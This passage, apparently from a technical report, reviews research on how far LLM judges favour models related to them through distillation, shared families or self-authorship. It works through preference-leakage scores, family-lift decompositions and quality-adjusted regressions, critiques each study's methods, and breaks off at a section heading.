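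### How much evidence each use needs

How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose keeping a related judge would do 20 times as much harm as replacing it. Replacing the judge is then worthwhile if the probability that it is related is above 1/20, or 5%. If a stylistic match raises that probability from 10% to 22%, the evaluator already had enough reason to replace the judge before seeing the match. Replacing it doesn't require a public claim that one model was distilled from another.

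Mentioning a suspected relationship in published results requires more care. The evaluator should repeat the match on fresh prompts, compare it with unrelated models of the same age, and report the test's error rates. Such evidence can support the claim that S's answers resemble T's more than those of the other models tested, but usually not the claim that S was trained on T. Adjusting S's score requires different evidence, because even knowing a model's lineage for certain doesn't show how many points it gained as a result.

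Now suppose that falsely accusing a developer in public would do 20 times as much harm as staying silent about a real case. An accusation would then be justified only if the probability that it was true were above 20/21, or about 95%. If that probability started at 10%, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 180, and the stylistic test above multiplies them by 2.6. A planted signal that caught 70% of students and gave one false alarm in a thousand would be strong enough, because a detection would multiply the odds by 700. Without such a signal, an accuser would need access records that outsiders can examine, or an admission from the developer.

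## Measuring inflation when the judge is related to the student's teacher

Even an evaluator who knows for certain that student S learned from teacher T, and that judge J belongs to T's family, doesn't know how many of S's 58 wins came from that relationship. The main attempt to measure the effect is *Preference Leakage*, which Li and colleagues first posted in February 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

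### Students that differ only in their teacher

Li and colleagues started from two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They chose versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, since developers often use other models' answers for that stage of training. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each base model on each teacher's answers, producing six students. They then compared students with the same base in pairs, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, using the three teachers as judges.

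The two students in a pair share a base model and a set of prompts, so they differ only in which teacher's answers they were trained on. One student may still be better because its teacher wrote better answers, so both teachers judge the same pair. If only quality mattered and the judges were equally good at recognising it, a student should have about the same win rate under both. If each judge favours its own student, each student will have a higher win rate when its own teacher is the judge.

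### The leakage score

Let $W_{i,j}$ be the percentage of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. For two teachers $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{j,j}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $W_{i,i}$ and $W_{i,j}$, the student's win rates with the two judges, and $A_j$ is the same average for the other student. Each fraction shows how far a student's win rate with its own teacher exceeds its average, as a proportion of that average. The score is the mean of the two fractions.

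On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge, an average of 45.95%. Its win rate with its own teacher as judge was 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above that average. Gemini's Mistral student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o. Its win rate with its own teacher was also 9.15 points above its average, but this is only a 16.9% increase because the average is higher. The reported score of 18.4% is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%.

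When every comparison has a winner and the students are evenly matched, each averaging a 50% win rate over the two judges, the score equals the gap between a student's two win rates in percentage points. A score of 23.6% then means that the student won about 61.8% of its comparisons with the related judge and 38.2% with the other.

The gap combines the favour one judge shows its student with the favour the other judge shows the rival. A leaderboard normally has one judge, so the score doesn't measure how many points a related judge adds there. The score is also relative, so five points above an average of 50% contribute 10% to it, while five points above an average of 20% contribute 25%.

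Ties make this second problem worse. Arena-Hard allows them, unlike AlpacaEval, but the score counts only outright wins. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their Mistral students on Arena-Hard, they called 35% and 40% of the comparisons ties, which lowered the averages in the denominators. Counting each tie as half a win for both students would reduce the published score from 28.7% to 17.7%.

This may explain why Li and colleagues find that leakage is generally higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. They suggest that harder questions or a different mix of topics may be responsible. For the four student pairs with large scores, the average is 26.1% on Arena-Hard and 18.8% on AlpacaEval. If ties count as half a win, the Arena-Hard average falls to 16.8%, so the benchmarks may not really differ. The AlpacaEval scores are easier to interpret.

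### Results by pair of teachers

The table gives each score averaged over the two benchmarks, in per cent. The last three rows come from a supplementary experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
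| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Most of the scores are well above zero, and the large ones are unlikely to be due to chance. When Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, all four scores comparing Gemini with GPT-4o or Llama were significantly above zero, but the two comparing GPT-4o with Llama were not. Three repeats of the Mistral experiment gave nearly identical results.

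The size of the effect is less stable than its direction. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, but lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. With Chinese training data and questions, the score for a Qwen3 8B student was 51.8% on Arena-Hard but only 12.3% on AlpacaEval. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore mean little.

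The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are harder to interpret, because the two judges serve as each other's baseline. A score of zero could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that one does and the other favours that same student equally. An evaluator needs a third opinion to tell these apart. Li and colleagues got one by having three people compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and taking the majority view. This table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first student named.

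| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 17.1 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 72.1 |

Gemini gave its own student 13 points more than people did when the student was compared with GPT-4o's, and 19 points more when it was compared with Llama's. GPT-4o gave its own student 5 or 6 points more than people did, which could easily be chance on 100 questions. Llama gave its student 3 points more in one comparison and 10 points fewer in the other. Li and colleagues also conclude that Gemini has the strongest bias and Llama the weakest, and suggest that a teacher with a more distinctive style passes on more traits that a judge can respond to.

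The 16.4% for Llama and Gemini probably comes mostly from Gemini, so it doesn't mean that both judges were biased. GPT-4o, the unrelated judge, gave Llama's student more wins than Llama did.

The last row shows how a low score can hide a preference. Both GPT-4o and Llama favoured GPT-4o's student more than people did, and the score cancels out any preference the two judges share. The score also depends heavily on which judge is the baseline. On all 805 AlpacaEval questions, GPT-4o's student won 61.6% with GPT-4o as judge, 60.3% with Llama and 65.8% with Gemini. With Gemini as the neutral judge, GPT-4o would appear slightly harsh on its own student.

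In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues offered a different explanation, that GPT-4o prefers Llama's style and therefore the answers of Llama's students. Their evidence was that GPT-4 had preferred Llama 2 to a group of other models in 79.5% of comparisons, while people had preferred it in 73.6%. A judge's preference for one model may extend to that model's students, but this is weak evidence for it because the gap is small and concerns older models. In the table above, GPT-4o also chose Llama's student less often than people did when the alternative was its own student.

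### Results by kinship

In the experiments so far, the judge was the teacher. Li and colleagues also tested more distant relationships, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
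| The teacher learned from the judge's answers, and used different prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Different series of one family | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

For the second and third rows, which the paper calls inheritance, the researchers took a Mistral model that had already learned from GPT-4o, had it answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a fresh Mistral model on its answers. They repeated this with a Mistral model that had learned from Gemini. The new students were never trained on text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the scores are about as high as for direct students. An evaluator who correctly identified the immediate teacher would have found a small Mistral model and seen no reason to avoid GPT-4o as the judge. The experiment tests only inheritance through learning from answers, not cases where the teacher and judge share weights.

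It is uncertain exactly what a student inherits from its teacher. Habits of phrasing and layout are the obvious candidates, and rewriting the answers to remove them lowers the score. But students can also pick up less visible traits, such as opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained teachers to agree more with one demographic group or another and then distilled them into three small students. The students' opinions shifted in the same direction as their teachers', even though the distillation data contained no opinion questions. A judge that shares those opinions might favour the student on questions where they matter, though the experiment didn't test any judges.

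The "same series" row is closest to the case of S and J. GPT-4 Turbo judged the student of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the student of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the students were evenly matched, a score of 8.9% would mean that each won about 54.5% of the time with its related judge and 45.5% with the judge related to its rival. If the two judges were equally biased, each would add four or five points to its related student's win rate. That is somewhat less than the seven-point difference between J and the unrelated judge in the example, and chance could easily produce an effect of that size on 100 questions.

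The judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The low score may reflect their more distant relationship to the teachers, as Li and colleagues suggest. But these were also the weakest judges in the study, and a judge that often chooses haphazardly will show little consistent preference, even for related models. A modern judge from a different series might therefore show more favouritism than the 2.8% measured here.

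### Training method, data share and student size

The score depends heavily on how the student learned from its teacher. It was 23.6%, as already reported, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student copies the teacher's answers. It was only 5.2% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on answers written by people, then sampled two answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one. The 5.2% is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval.

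This is probably because the teacher contributed only its choices, so the student had much less of the teacher's writing to imitate. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The DPO result suggests that such training would inflate Claude's scores for DeepSeek less than copying Claude's answers would, though reinforcement learning isn't DPO and the 5.2% figure comes from a single pair of teachers.

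*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden traits can reach a student through scores alone. In the study, a judge with a hidden fondness for some animal, such as elephants, scored a student's lists of invented words or numbers. The main judge was the student's own base model with an added instruction, so these results may not apply to a judge from another developer.

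Li and colleagues also tried putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, without any training. The score was −2.7%, so there was no sign of leakage.

In practice, developers rarely train a model only on one teacher's answers. To test more realistic mixtures, the team kept the total at 30,000 examples but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the teacher. The rest came either from people or from a variety of other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share under both mixtures, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. The headline scores come from models trained entirely on the teacher's answers, so they are probably near the upper end for this kind of training. A real model with several teachers should usually show less leakage.

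Student size has a weaker effect. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for students built on Llama 3 fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 24.5% at 3 billion and 23.4% at 8 billion. The Qwen2.5 students don't follow such a neat line:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 31.1 | 30.6 | 35.4 | 27.2 | 27.9 |

Li and colleagues propose that small models mostly learn features that recur constantly, such as format, while larger ones also learn the content. That's plausible, but the decline is modest and the largest student had only 14 billion parameters, so extrapolating to the much larger models at the top of current leaderboards would be guesswork.

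### Questions with and without a definite answer

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions by subject and calculated a score for each group. Leakage was lowest in mathematics and higher in programming and writing. They also sorted the reasons that judges gave for their verdicts, and found less leakage for fairly objective reasons, like completeness, than for reasons like fairness. This fits the earlier point that style has more influence when a judge must choose between two correct answers.

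The paper contradicts itself about these results. After presenting them, it concludes in one sentence that leakage is more significant for objective questions and dimensions. The data, the paragraph's heading and the abstract's summary of the findings all support the opposite conclusion, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake.

### Evidence from a real leaderboard

Controlled experiments with student models show that leakage can happen, but not how much it has distorted published rankings. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna, which learned from GPT models' answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena. The GPT-4 preview itself ranked one place higher. The researchers take this as a sign that leakage substantially affects real leaderboards,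 even more than a judge's bias towards its own answers.

This is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. An average of 1.33 places over three models is only four places in total, in a comparison of about 40 models. The two leaderboards also use different questions and scoring methods, so many models with no connection to GPT-4 will have moved by a place or two. We can't tell whether Vicuna's shift is unusual without knowing how far those models moved. The comparison with self-preference is based on just one model, which moved one place.

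### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 are all from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the full experiment with current teachers and judges. In the closest study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 exercises with feedback for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the fine-tuned models' feedback on 200 further exercises, using seven measures such as correctness and safety.

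DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if Claude favoured students of Claude, the scores it gave should rise relative to GPT's as the students saw more of Claude's text. For correctness, scored from 0 to 1, this happened with the Qwen student. Claude's average was 0.059 above GPT's after 1,000 examples and 0.168 above after 3,800. But with the Granite student the difference shrank from 0.200 to 0.148. None of the seven measures moved in the predicted direction for both students, and the researchers conclude that their evidence doesn't support a bias towards the data's source.

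This test doesn't do much to rule out a bonus either. Every student learned from Claude, so there were no students of another teacher to compare them with. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples, so even the smallest training set here was large enough to leave a strong fingerprint. If Claude gave all its students the same bonus, this test would miss it. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose as the teacher's share of the data increased, but here that share was always 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an unusually strict grader on several measures, which makes it a poor baseline, and no expert graded the answers.

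Other work extends the idea to judges that are themselves students. Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a large model. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that such a judge learns to favour answers written by the model whose verdicts it was trained on. An evaluator can therefore create a related judge by accident, even when the candidate's developer has disclosed everything. To reduce the bias, the study uses a second, assistant model to help prepare the training data. The small judge learns from verdicts that both models agree on, and from feedback in which the assistant points out serious flaws so that minor ones get less emphasis. This reduced the bias on six benchmarks with little loss of accuracy.

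A related problem can arise in search systems when the same model supplies the relevance labels for training and evaluates the results. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for the labels and a different one for the final evaluation. With the independent judge, a system trained directly on the first judge's labels scored 0.577 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. A second system that had learned from the first one's output scored 0.771. The study attributes the gap to the first system having learned quirks of the labelling judge that the independent judge didn't reward. This is a hypothesis, since the two systems also had different designs. The study also acknowledges that separating the judges can't remove whatever they absorbed from the same pretraining data.

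Some researchers now routinely exclude related judges. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distils several teachers into very small models that summarise and label articles. It uses three judges from Google, Nvidia and Mistral, and excludes judges from the same model families as the teachers or students. The judges check each answer against the full article, never against the teacher's answer, and a finding counts only if it holds for each judge alone.

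## Separating favouritism from real quality when judge and candidate share a family

Li and colleagues could train students that differed only in their teacher, but nobody can do that with models that already exist. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers 62% of the time, it may be favouring its own family, or Qwen's answers may be better than the rest. Family preference is only the part of the 62% that answer quality doesn't explain, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality. The same problem affects self-preference, the better-studied bias of judges towards their own answers.

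That estimate can come from other judges, from people, or from how the judge treats equally poor answers by other models. All of these can also be wrong or biased, and they sometimes give different results for the same judge.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) studied four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). Each judge evaluated answers from its own family but never its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

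A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the pair counts as a tie. Averaging these results gives $P(j,c)$, the support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$, which Awuni and colleagues break down as

$$P(j,c)=\mu+a_j+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is judge $j$'s generosity across candidates, and $b_c$ is candidate $c$'s strength as rated by all the judges together. The interaction $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. Family preference appears in $\gamma_{ff}$, where judge and candidate both belong to family $f$. Generosity drops out in pairwise comparison because one candidate's win is another's loss, so every judge's average support is 0.5.

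The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three candidates 0.460 on average, an apparent bias of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, an apparent bias of −0.004. But in terms of the model, this difference equals

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$$

so it includes the family's strength as well as the judge's favouritism. Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest.

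We can instead keep the candidate fixed and change the judge. Qwen averaged 0.544 from the three judges outside its family, and its own judge gave it 0.076 more. Yi averaged only 0.421 from the three judges outside its family, and its own judge also gave it 0.076 more. This difference, which I'll call the lift, equals $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, with no term for the candidate's strength. Yi's judge had looked impartial only because its favouritism made up for its family's weaker answers.

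| Family | Own judge's support | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Apparent bias | Lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |

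All four lifts are positive and average 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The correlation with family strength is 0.95 for the apparent bias and −0.24 for the lift, but four families are too few to estimate either precisely.

When the lift is 6.7 points, a related judge adds about 5 points compared with an impartial one. On average the judges gave their own family about 0.55 and each of the others about 0.483, while impartial judges would average 0.5 across the four families. The rest of the lift arises because rival judges favour their own families at this one's expense. Awuni and colleagues also report lifts adjusted with Bradley–Terry ratings, which estimate each candidate's strength from its wins and losses. The adjusted lifts run from 2.5 to 6.3 points, three quarters of the figures in the table. They therefore equal $\gamma_{ff}$ itself and are the better guide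 to how much one related judge adds.

### How far to trust the lift

To check their result against human opinion, Awuni and colleagues had three people with graduate training in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. They excluded one rater whose ratings were poor. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, being related to the judge raised a candidate's odds of support by about 45%. Adjusting for the human verdicts left the increase almost unchanged, at 47%.

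This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adjusting for quality could hardly have changed the estimate, whatever the raters thought. Every answer went to all four judges, so an answer's quality can't be related to whether its judge was a relative. It would be more informative to know whether people side with the related judge or with the others when the judges disagree. A Qwen judge might detect real merits in Qwen's answers that other judges miss, and the resulting lift would be mistaken for favouritism.

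The size of the lift is also less certain than its direction. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, it fell to 3.7. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6, but that isn't quite a replication. The main judges were the larger models and never scored their own answers, so the smaller models presumably wrote those answers. If so, the rerun measured self-preference. The study covers only open models from 2024 and English prompts, with no mathematics or code. More than half the pairs became ties because the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, which may have hidden some favouritism.

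Judges can differ widely over a candidate even when none of them is related to it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. But GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus, and GPT-OSS-120B rated them 10 to 15 points below it, though neither judge is known to be related to Qwen3-235B. If a judge scores one related candidate highly, that could easily be a disagreement of this kind rather than favouritism. Awuni and colleagues' result is more convincing because it appears in all four families.

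### The same comparison with newer models

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, similarly held the answers fixed for eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one. A judge's self-preference is the average rank the other seven judges gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself.

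The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers highly, so the fact that it ranked them above 99.4% of competing answers overstates its bias. It placed them only 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.32 positions higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 positions, and the average was 1.22 positions. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right.

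For families, the average was 1.27 positions, but this combines a judge's favour for its own answers with its favour for those of the other model in its family, its sibling. Ansari and colleagues say their analysis can't separate the two. Their averages do allow a rough estimate, though, if both give every model equal weight. Let $A$ be the favour for the judge's own answer and $B$ the favour for its sibling's, both measured against the six judges from other families. Then

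$$\frac{A+B}{2}=1.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A-\frac{B}{7}=1.22$$

The second equation contains $B$ because the seven judges in the self-preference comparison include the sibling, which also favours the answer. Solving the equations gives a bias of about 1.4 positions for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, so replacing a judge with its sibling would have removed little of the bias on these questions.

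By contrast, a study in which the models wrote nothing found almost no average self-preference after adjusting for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 showed the biggest gap, giving its own selections 4.88 on average and other models' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, average self-preference was 0.003 points. A simple classifier could match half of the selections to the right model, but they contained no prose by the model that chose them. Self-preference may therefore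 depend more on how an answer is written than on the choices behind it, though choosing story elements is an unusual task.

### Using human scores as the standard

Instead of relying on other judges, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took people's scores as the measure of quality. Simply subtracting the human score from the judge's score wouldn't work, because some judges are generous to everybody. They therefore used a regression that estimates generosity and favouritism separately. In slightly simplified notation, the score that judge $j$ gives model $m$ for prompt $i$ on quality $d$ is

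$$J_{idmj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_jH_{idm}+\theta_j\,[m=j]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{sibling}]+\eta_d+\varepsilon_{idmj}$$

The terms in square brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

- $H_{idm}$ is the human score for the same answer, and $\beta_j$ is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one.
- $\alpha$ is a common starting point, and $\delta_j$ is how generous or strict the judge is with every model.
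- $\theta_j$ is self-preference, the bonus a judge gives its own answers.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is family preference, the bonus for answers by other models in the judge's family $F(j)$. It leaves out the judge's own answers, so it isn't mixed up with self-preference.
- $\eta_d$ allows for qualities that judges generally score higher or lower than people do, and $\varepsilon_{idmj}$ is the remaining error.

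In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 0.8, self-preference is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If people give the judge's own answer only 0.2, the judge gives it 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, almost the same as the other model's 0.40, so the judge appears fair. If people give its own answer 0.8, the judge gives it 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, and the gap of 0.49 is nearly twice the real bias. The bonus is 0.25 in all three cases, but the gap between the judge's scores equals the bonus only when the answers are equally good.

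Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to nine models, which answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on up to six qualities, including correctness, completeness and helpfulness. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed self-preference. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than they deserved. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

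These effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the bias was comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results held with controls for length, with other forms of regression, and with the weakest models removed. They also held when the quality scores came from a family of outside models instead of people.

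Errors in the human scores can still make a judge appear to show self-preference when it has none. The raters were unanimous 81% of the time, but largely because most answers deserved high scores. Their average Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28.

Suppose a judge has no favourites and its own answers really are 0.10 better than the rest, but half the variation in the human scores for each model's answers is random error. In the regression, the judge's scores will then rise by only 0.5 for each point on the human scale, instead of 1. As a result, 0.05 of the judge's advantage will count as quality and the other 0.05 as self-preference. If its answers are below average instead, the same fair judge will look too hard on itself.

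This could explain part of the pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are strong models and Llama 3 8B is a weak one. It doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers most harshly on faithfulness to the source text, where people saw little difference between models. Averaging ratings from more raters per answer would reduce the problem.

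### Why hard questions can look like self-preference

When questions have definite answers, researchers can check quality instead of estimating it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because their answers were correct more often. The study counted a preference as harmful only when the judge chose its own wrong answer over a better one. Stronger models did this less often overall, because they made fewer mistakes, but more often on questions they got wrong.

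Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this overstates the bias. A judge that got a question wrong will probably have trouble recognising the right answer. For example, a judge that can't solve a problem and picks at random between a right and a wrong answer will choose the wrong one half the time, whoever wrote it. When the wrong answer is its own, a researcher who expects a fair judge never to choose it will record a 50% bias.

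Their remedy is to change the author. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and replace the judge's answer with another model's that also lost to the reference. The judge then compares this substitute with the same reference answer. Self-preference is the difference

$$\Delta=s(\text{own poor answer})-s(\text{other model's poor answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference, averaged over both orders. If several substitutes are available, they use the average.

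Llama 3.1 8B was a poor judge of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it showed no measurable self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers a probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, a real self-preference of about 19 points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the baseline removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. As the explanation predicts, the judges' verdicts on hard questions were also about as uncertain when they compared their own answers as when they compared another model's, with a correlation of 0.85.

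However, the 89.6% is easy to misread, because it matches a simple average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and task. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured its own poor answers less than other models'. About half of all the combinations still showed statistically significant self-preference, and in those, about a quarter of the originally measured self-preference remained on average.

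What remains is also concentrated in the larger judges, which evaluators are more likely to use. On MMLU, self-preference rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters (billions) | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining self-preference (points) | 2.8 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 19.3 |

A large judge may choose its own wrong answer because it repeats, when judging, the mistake it made when answering. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitute responses with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own versions by 8 to 13 points. So these judges were responding to something besides the final answer, perhaps the explanation.

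The method works less well when no answer is simply right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used the majority verdict of three outside models, following *Beyond the Surface* (2025), but two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries a probability of 49% and other models' inferior summaries 67%. GPT-4 may have rated its own summaries too low, or the other models, which were newer and included DeepSeek-V3, may have written better ones.

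Roytburg and colleagues measured only self-preference, but an evaluator could adapt the method to families by comparing a sibling's wrong answers with those of unrelated models. The adapted method would still not measure how a judge chooses between two correct answers.

### When the standard is biased

Each way of measuring quality can make a fair judge look biased, or hide a real bias.

| Standard of quality | What an evaluator needs | What can look like favouritism | What can hide favouritism |
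|---|---|---|---|
| Other judges | Several families judging the same answers | Rival judges favour their own relatives, or miss real merits | All the judges like the same family's style |
| Human scores | Reliable ratings of a sample of answers | Random errors in the ratings, or good answers in a style people dislike | People and the judge share an unjustified taste |
| Equally poor answers | An answer key or outside panel, and other models' poor answers to the same questions | The substitutes are worse than the judge's own answers | The substitutes come from relatives, or are better than the judge's own answers |

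These differences can change whether a real judge appears to favour its own family. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that also had human votes. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 0.101 higher than the voters did, and the other four developers' models 0.072 lower on average. The difference of 0.173 looks like clear family preference, since the Anthropic models were older relatives of Opus 5.5 and not Opus 5.5 itself.

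Using other judges as the standard gives a less clear answer. GPT-6 Luna scored the same Anthropic models 0.245 higher than the voters did, which makes Opus 5.5 look harsh on its own family. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them 0.110 lower, which makes Opus 5.5 look very generous. Against the average of the two, Opus 5.5's lift is only about 0.03. Luna's scores matched the voters' least closely of the five judges, perhaps because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. An evaluator might reasonably give Luna less weight for that reason, but that decision again relies on the human votes.

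Han and Kim point out that their figures can't show whether the judges or the voters were right. If voters reward appealing presentation over accuracy, a judge that gives more weight to accuracy will seem to favour whichever family is more accurate. If the voters are right, Opus 5.5 favours its own family, and Luna favours a family other than its own even more strongly.

For student S, human verdicts on the same answers would help show whether judge J or the unrelated judge was wrong, provided the raters checked the content and didn't just pick the style they liked.

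## How large same-family favouritism is in different kinds of grading

Studies measure favouritism in different units, so their results can't be compared directly. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 percentage points in pairwise support, while leakage scores are percentages of an average win rate. Other studies use ratios of error rates, positions in a ranking, or points on a grading scale. The same judge can have a ratio of 20 on one measure and a shift of two points on another, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean more favouritism.

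### Yes-or-no criteria that a program can check

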